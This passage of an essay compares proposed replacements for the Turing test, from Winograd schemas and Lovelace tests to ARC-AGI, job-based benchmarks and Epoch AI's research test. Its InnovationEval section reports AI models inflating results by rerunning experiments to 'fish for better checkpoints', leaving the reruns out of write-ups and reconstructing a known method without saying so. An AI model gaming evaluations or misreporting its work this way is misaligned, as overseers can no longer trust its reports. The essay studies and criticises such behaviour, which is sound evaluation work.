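| The crocodile question, put to a recent language model | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not, since people have written about it since 2013 |
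| Chandra and colleagues' physics problems | No, the experts had answers | Yes | Yes, though the techniques were familiar |

Judges notice when a question is new to them, but this kind of novelty is irrelevant. An interrogator may think a question about crocodiles is original when it repeats a famous example. Chollet distinguishes handling situations that are new to the system from handling those that are new to both the system and its developers, and he thinks only the second rules out help from the developers. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game may reach a position it has never played, but it shows no flexibility, because its method already covers every position.

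With language models, a question that is new to the designers can also be in the training text already, since nobody has read all of it. Unpublished problems, such as those of Chandra and colleagues, avoid this difficulty. In 2019 Chollet compared the deep-learning models of the time to tables that match each new case to the most similar old one, though he allowed that later methods might do better. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the physics problems plainly required more than this kind of matching.

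Novelty is also a matter of degree. The gazelle question is only slightly new to someone who has read about the crocodile but not the gazelle. Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have met. At the first level above no generalisation, a program trained on photographs of cats recognises a cat in another photograph. At the next, which he calls flexibility, a robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. At the highest, a system handles tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met before. He tries to measure this distance with the term D, but D relies on shortest programs, as K does, so an examiner can only estimate it.

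### Whether flexibility can be feigned

A machine can fake mistakes and ignorance, but it can't fake flexibility in the same way, because if it finds a workable solution to a problem nobody prepared it for, it has solved the problem. Neither a machine nor a person can seem more capable than they are for long when the problems are new and the judge can check the answers.

If either condition fails, pretence becomes possible. The head teacher in Armstrong's story faked a broad education by knowing the questions in advance. A chatbot asked for a business plan can fake planning ability if the judge reads the plan but never tries it, since a bad plan can sound as good as a workable one. Luck can also produce the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone who tosses a coin has an even chance of answering the crocodile question correctly, but only about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten such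 questions right.

Block's machine would answer every question well without any flexibility, which seems to make it an exception, but it meets no new problems because its programmers foresaw them all. A defender of flexibility can therefore say that the machine only appears flexible, as the school does, through advance preparation on an absurd scale. Legg and Hutter would call the machine intelligent and see nothing to explain. The disagreement has little effect for machines that anyone could build, since Shieber's calculation shows that preparation on that scale is impossible.

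A machine can hide its flexibility by pretending to be ignorant, so a test of flexibility can wrongly fail a system that has a reason to seem incapable. But pretending to be ignorant can't help it pass, the way it sometimes can in the imitation game.

### People who cope badly with the unexpected

Defining intelligence as the ability to cope with new situations might seem to exclude people who cope with them badly. Some autistic people find sudden changes of routine very distressing. Someone with dementia may cook well in their own kitchen and be lost in a new one. Many others freeze when plans change, though they would know what to do if they had a minute to think.

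Descartes meant his tests to show whether a creature had a mind, so a human who failed one would have been a serious problem for him. He avoided this in the language test by claiming that even the dullest people pass. His claim that reason is a universal instrument is harder to defend, because everyone struggles with some problems. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but do worse than one of the simplest computer rules when they have to find the longest route. Human flexibility is broad, but it mainly covers the kinds of problems people encounter.

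Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both score intelligence by degree, so neither leads to a verdict of "no mind". They can still give a low score to a person who learns slowly, and because both are based on results, they do not distinguish distress from inability. Treating flexibility as evidence of intelligence is less harsh, because success with a new problem counts strongly in favour of intelligence, while failure, which can have many other causes, counts only weakly against it.

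The choice of problem also matters. Nearly everyone handles some novelty every day, at least in conversation. Someone who is lost in a strange kitchen may still understand a sentence they have never heard before, and an examiner who tested people only in kitchens would miss that ability.

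## Tests proposed in place of imitation

Researchers have proposed replacing the Turing test with pronoun puzzles, story-writing tasks, contests with several events, puzzles on coloured grids, paid work and original research. For each test, we can ask whether feigned weakness or memorised material helps a system do well, and whether the system must resemble a person.

In the imitation game, the system must resemble a person, and feigning weakness helps whenever interrogators accept it. Memorised material helps only to the extent that interrogators ask predictable questions.

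### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who devised the crocodile question, had already helped design a replacement for the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) wanted a test that would let a machine show it was thinking without pretending to be anybody.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to a different thing in each. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the solver has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. People know from everyday experience that it's the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave an example in 1972 about councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because they feared, or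 advocated, violence.

Changing the word defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, so this program scores about 50%, the same as by guessing. People score about 95%. A machine cannot evade the question by changing the subject, because it must choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

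Levesque and colleagues also tried to rule out questions that a program could answer from word associations. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racing car that zoomed past a school bus, they changed the car to a delivery truck because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. They thought access to a vast amount of English text would probably not help much with the remaining questions.

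Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the main collection reached only 150. Some could still be solved from common phrasing alone. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be "moving out of it on Thursday". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) notes that Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set could be solved using simple word patterns.

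The organisers held the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, which came mostly from existing texts and were not in pairs. The best system got 58% right. According to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers considered 90% a pass. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

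Language models then improved quickly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score above chance on the original sentences was 57.1%, in 2018. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% in May 2019 with a model trained on similar problems, and another team reached 90.1% that November. By then, crowd workers had written about 44,000 more sentences of roughly the same kind, although many of these sentences broke Levesque's rules.

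Some people had predicted this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's three designers, agree that the scores did not show that the models had common sense. A model trained to resolve pronouns might use the fact that small things fit into large ones only for that task, and not for others such as planning how to load a van. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice. When other researchers corrected for lenient scoring, leftover word cues and test sentences that had leaked into the training text, the models'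 performance dropped significantly.

The designers considered asking for explanations but saw no clear way to mark them. An examiner would have to judge whether each free-form explanation was good enough, and a vague but fluent one might pass. One of the test's main attractions was that it avoided this kind of judgement.

Current language models can explain the trophy sentence as easily as they can answer it, and they can do many other things that depend on knowing how objects fit together. People who think these models have common sense can cite these abilities as evidence. The 90% score from 2019 is poor evidence either way, because the model that achieved it could do little else.

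A machine can solve Winograd schemas without resembling a person, but it needs to know about human life. In one example, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the machine has to work out who is ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this example might not work as well where college is nearly free.

### Asking for something new

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer her friend Charles Babbage was designing, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing replied in 1950 that machines surprised him often. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test. A machine passes if

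1. it produces something, such as a story,
2. it did so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault, and
3. its designers, or others with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the result from its design and its stored knowledge.

Giving no credit for behavior the programmer can explain is an ingenious way to discount feigned weakness. If a programmer makes a chatbot misspell a word every few lines, the misspellings don't count, because the programmer can explain them. The same goes for Weintraub's whimsy and for the arithmetic errors of a program written to skip carrying.

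But the result depends on how much the designers understand. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a program that composed short stories about betrayal, and it failed the test because they knew how it worked. Engineers who train a large language model don't write its rules, and they usually can't explain why it chose one phrase over another. On a simple reading of the third condition, almost any limerick the model writes would pass, and so would a strange mistake that nobody could trace. A stricter reading would give the engineers years to investigate, which would delay any pass until they gave up.

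Mark Riedl, in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), dropped the condition about explanation. In his version, a human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work and sets constraints on it in ordinary language, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request would be reasonable for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right kind and meets the constraints, even if the work isn't good. The evaluator can then add constraints until the machine fails, which gives a score instead of a single verdict.

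Turing's witness who "never could write poetry" would fail this test at once, and stored stories would be little use against a long list of odd constraints. The machine doesn't have to sound human. Today's chatbots can write the story about the cat in seconds, so only long lists are still informative. If a system independently meets each constraint 98% of the time, it will meet all of five constraints 90% of the time but all of fifty only 36%. Lists that long largely test care and memory, which matter but aren't what Lovelace had in mind.

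### Several events instead of one

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in Scientific American that machines can win Turing's game by "feigning ignorance". He had first proposed that a program should watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something. In January 2015 he and two colleagues gathered about 50 researchers in Texas, who settled on a competition with several events because no single test can measure intelligence, just as no single event can measure athletic ability.

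One proposal was a contest with several events. Machines would solve Winograd schemas in one and sit the science exams that schoolchildren take in another. In a third, a robot would build things from parts or toy blocks, following instructions such as "attach a garage to the house", and then explain what it had done. IBM researchers suggested a set of tasks, such as translating speech and summarising recordings, that computers would grade without human judges.

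A machine that evades questions would do badly in all of these tests. Memorised material is a bigger worry. To guard against it, one group at the workshop wanted computers to generate the questions, and Stuart Shieber wanted organisers to give awards only to systems that other researchers could inspect and rerun.

Using several events makes it harder to win with one trick, but a developer can still prepare for each event separately. Someone could build five specialist programs and a switch that sends each task to the right one. Like Descartes's machine, which needs a separate arrangement for every action, this system could not handle a sixth task. The organisers could address this by adding an event without announcing it, as Stuart Armstrong proposed for the Turing test.

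Progress on the individual events has been uneven but often fast. The article quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying that no program could score above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 his institute's program correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on such a test.

### Coloured grids

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. With his 2019 paper he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs contain green outlines on a black background, and the outputs are identical except that every black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The solver has to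 produce the whole output grid, and a single wrong square counts as a failure.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't reuse the solution to an earlier one. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry that people acquire in early childhood. Chollet wanted to give people and machines roughly the same starting knowledge, so that differences in score would reflect differences in learning.

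People's scores depend on who takes the test. Two early testers got 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, but 1,729 crowd workers averaged only 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. At least one worker in ten solved nearly every puzzle, which shows that people can solve them, but not that most people can.

The organisers have replaced the test twice as machines caught up. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but uses harder rules, and includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and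 the goal. The score compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try, so 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

| Version | People | Leading machine results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% (two testers); 64% (crowd workers, public puzzles) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | About $12 a puzzle |
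| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) | Contest limit of about 42 cents a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100%, by definition of the scale | 81.2% in the standard set-up (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% with OpenAI's own (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $19,000 to $26,000 for the best runs of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |

Costs have fallen as scores have risen. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at about 1/400 of the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score among 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest was 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% target a year later, with Yi-Chia Chen's entry first. The teams had to run their programs offline on limited hardware.

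*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It runs several copies of a language model. Each copy writes and tests a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs, and another copy then inspects and revises the candidate answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Levesque wanted questions that no simple trick could answer, and these methods look much more like working out the answer than using a trick.

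### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's software, it also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

The programs differ in what the model can remember. In the standard program, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. The foundation uses the standard program to compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard program understated what an earlier model could do. That model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics,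 but its verified score in July was 7.78%.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is good. A person who had to play a game while forgetting every thought they didn't write down would also do badly, and few people would blame their intelligence. The lower score is still useful to a company that plans to run models under those conditions, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules.

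Some of the other high scores deserve less weight. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99%, but on the public games, using software that makes a model write out the rules of each game as a program. Also, when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total.

### How much is practice?

Keeping the test puzzles hidden stops developers from storing the answers, which is why ARC Prize says that nobody can memorise the games in ARC-AGI-3. Developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and several of the best results came after some training of this kind.

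The organisers tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, because the organisers provide those puzzles for practice. Models usually receive the grids as digits, each standing for a colour. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) reports that some models used the correct colours without being told the code, which suggests that they had seen ARC puzzles in training, though nobody had announced this. One of Frieder's selected submissions in each contest used a model that had also learnt from recordings of earlier attempts, although it did no training on the test games.

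Small models show roughly how far practice alone can go. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a model from scratch in an hour and a half on only the puzzles, with the answers to the test inputs hidden. It got 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where every idea needed also appears in the training set, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026 another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. So a system can learn a good part of this skill from the puzzles alone, but the leading systems evidently add something more.

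We can't say how much more, because companies don't publish how much relevant practice their systems have had. The scores do show that the systems can solve puzzles they haven't seen, though they may know that kind of puzzle well.

### Doing people's jobs

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the employment test, which would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He hoped for a general system that could learn jobs from training and experience, as people do, rather than a separate program for every job.

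The share of jobs a machine can do matters because a machine can do one job without being intelligent. A dishwasher, for example, does work that people used to do for wages. Failing the test also proves little about a person, since many intelligent people couldn't get hired as accountants.

*GDPval* (2025) tests machines on samples of professional work. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. A typical task, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing, takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals compare a machine's attempt with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or call a tie. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

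A blind comparison closely resembles the imitation game. A judge looks at two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a person and one from a machine, and chooses the better one. A machine that planted a mistake to seem human would therefore be less likely to be chosen.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

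The tests gave such different results partly because their tasks differ. GDPval's tasks come with a clear brief and all the necessary files, and the result is usually a document. The freelance projects are longer, and many require drawing, sound or animation software, where one corrupted file ruins the delivery. A system that writes excellent memos could do well on GDPval and fail almost completely on the freelance projects.

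Both sets of scores are from 2025, before any of the strongest current models existed. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. More recently, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards, so the result is better evidence of the gap between high test scores and reliable work than of how models perform in jobs in general.

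Memorised material helps with work tasks, but this is less of a problem than it is for puzzles. Much of a tax adviser's value lies in knowing the rules, and clients don't mind whether an answer is original as long as it is right. Because memorisation helps, good work on routine tasks is only moderate evidence of flexibility. Evasion doesn't help, since clients don't pay freelancers who say they can't do the task.

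### Rediscovering a discovery

Original research should be the hardest task to prepare for, because nobody has the answer yet, but that also makes it hard to grade. Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids this problem by testing whether a model can match a human discovery that it hasn't read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round.

The discovery was SDPO, a way of training language models in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

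Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning raises the best score because training results vary by chance. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method does nothing. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

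In the imitation game, a machine may gain by hiding what it can do. Here the risk is that it exaggerates, and an examiner who read only the write-ups would have been too impressed. Owen and Bye found the exaggeration because they checked the experiments.

The test was usable only briefly in its original form. Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished, and these models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it had searched its starting code for the method's name. It still didn't match the original paper. Neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

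One discovery is a small sample, and a successful paper is a hard standard to meet. Most human researchers would probably not have matched it either, given the same problem and computing time. The result is better evidence that these models couldn't yet replace strong AI researchers than that they couldn't handle anything new.

Results in other fields have been very different. Astra solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, and AI agents have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Part of the reason may be that machines can check their own progress more easily in some fields than in others. A proof checker shows immediately whether a step is valid, whereas experiments in training language models are slow and noisy, and a bad idea can look good for a while. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that tests with easily verified answers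 reveal little about research where success is harder to recognise.

### When a test becomes a target

All these tests become less informative once developers start working towards them. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, researchers usually notice that a new test is within reach of current techniques, then the leading companies adopt it as a goal and add similar problems to the training data. Mathematics questions that were extremely hard for language models in the early 2020s became routine within a few years.

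Goodhart's law applies here too. A rising score can mean that the system has become more capable in general or that it has practised one kind of question.

The ARC tests provide some evidence of this kind, but it is hard to interpret. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out the next month, the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51%. Part of the drop had nothing to do with flexibility, because the new test scored moves instead of answers and the standard software discarded the models' reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the earlier scores reflected practice with grids. Six months later Astra passed the human baseline and was also much better at physics, programming and mathematics, and practice on puzzles alone is unlikely to have improved all of those.

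Examiners can slow the process by keeping questions hidden, changing the format without warning, and using problems that nobody has solved. But hidden questions prevent outsiders from checking the marking, and new formats introduce ways to fail that have nothing to do with intelligence. Faisal reports that the ARC organisers plan a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

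Tests also differ in what training towards them produces. Training hard for the imitation game produces a machine that is good at seeming human, including by making typing errors, while training hard for GDPval produces one that is good at legal briefs and engineering drawings, even if its score overstates how well it would do in an unfamiliar job. Goodhart's law does less damage when the tested task is valuable and the examiner checks the work. If the examiner is careless, as a reader of Sol's write-up might have been, training rewards whatever looks like good work.

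| Test | Does feigned weakness help? | Does memorised material help? | Must the system resemble a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes, if interrogators accept it | Yes, if questions are predictable | Yes |
| Winograd schemas | No | Yes, especially practice on similar sentences | No, but it needs knowledge of human life |
| Lovelace test (2001) | No, because designers can explain it | Only if designers can't trace it | No |
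| Riedl's version (2014) | No | Little, once there are many constraints | No |
| Marcus's set of events | No | Yes, for events announced in advance | No |
| ARC-AGI | No | Practice on similar puzzles helps; stored answers don't | No |
| Paid work | No | Yes, as it does for people | No |
| Epoch AI's research test | No, though exaggeration may | Yes, once the system has read the paper | No |
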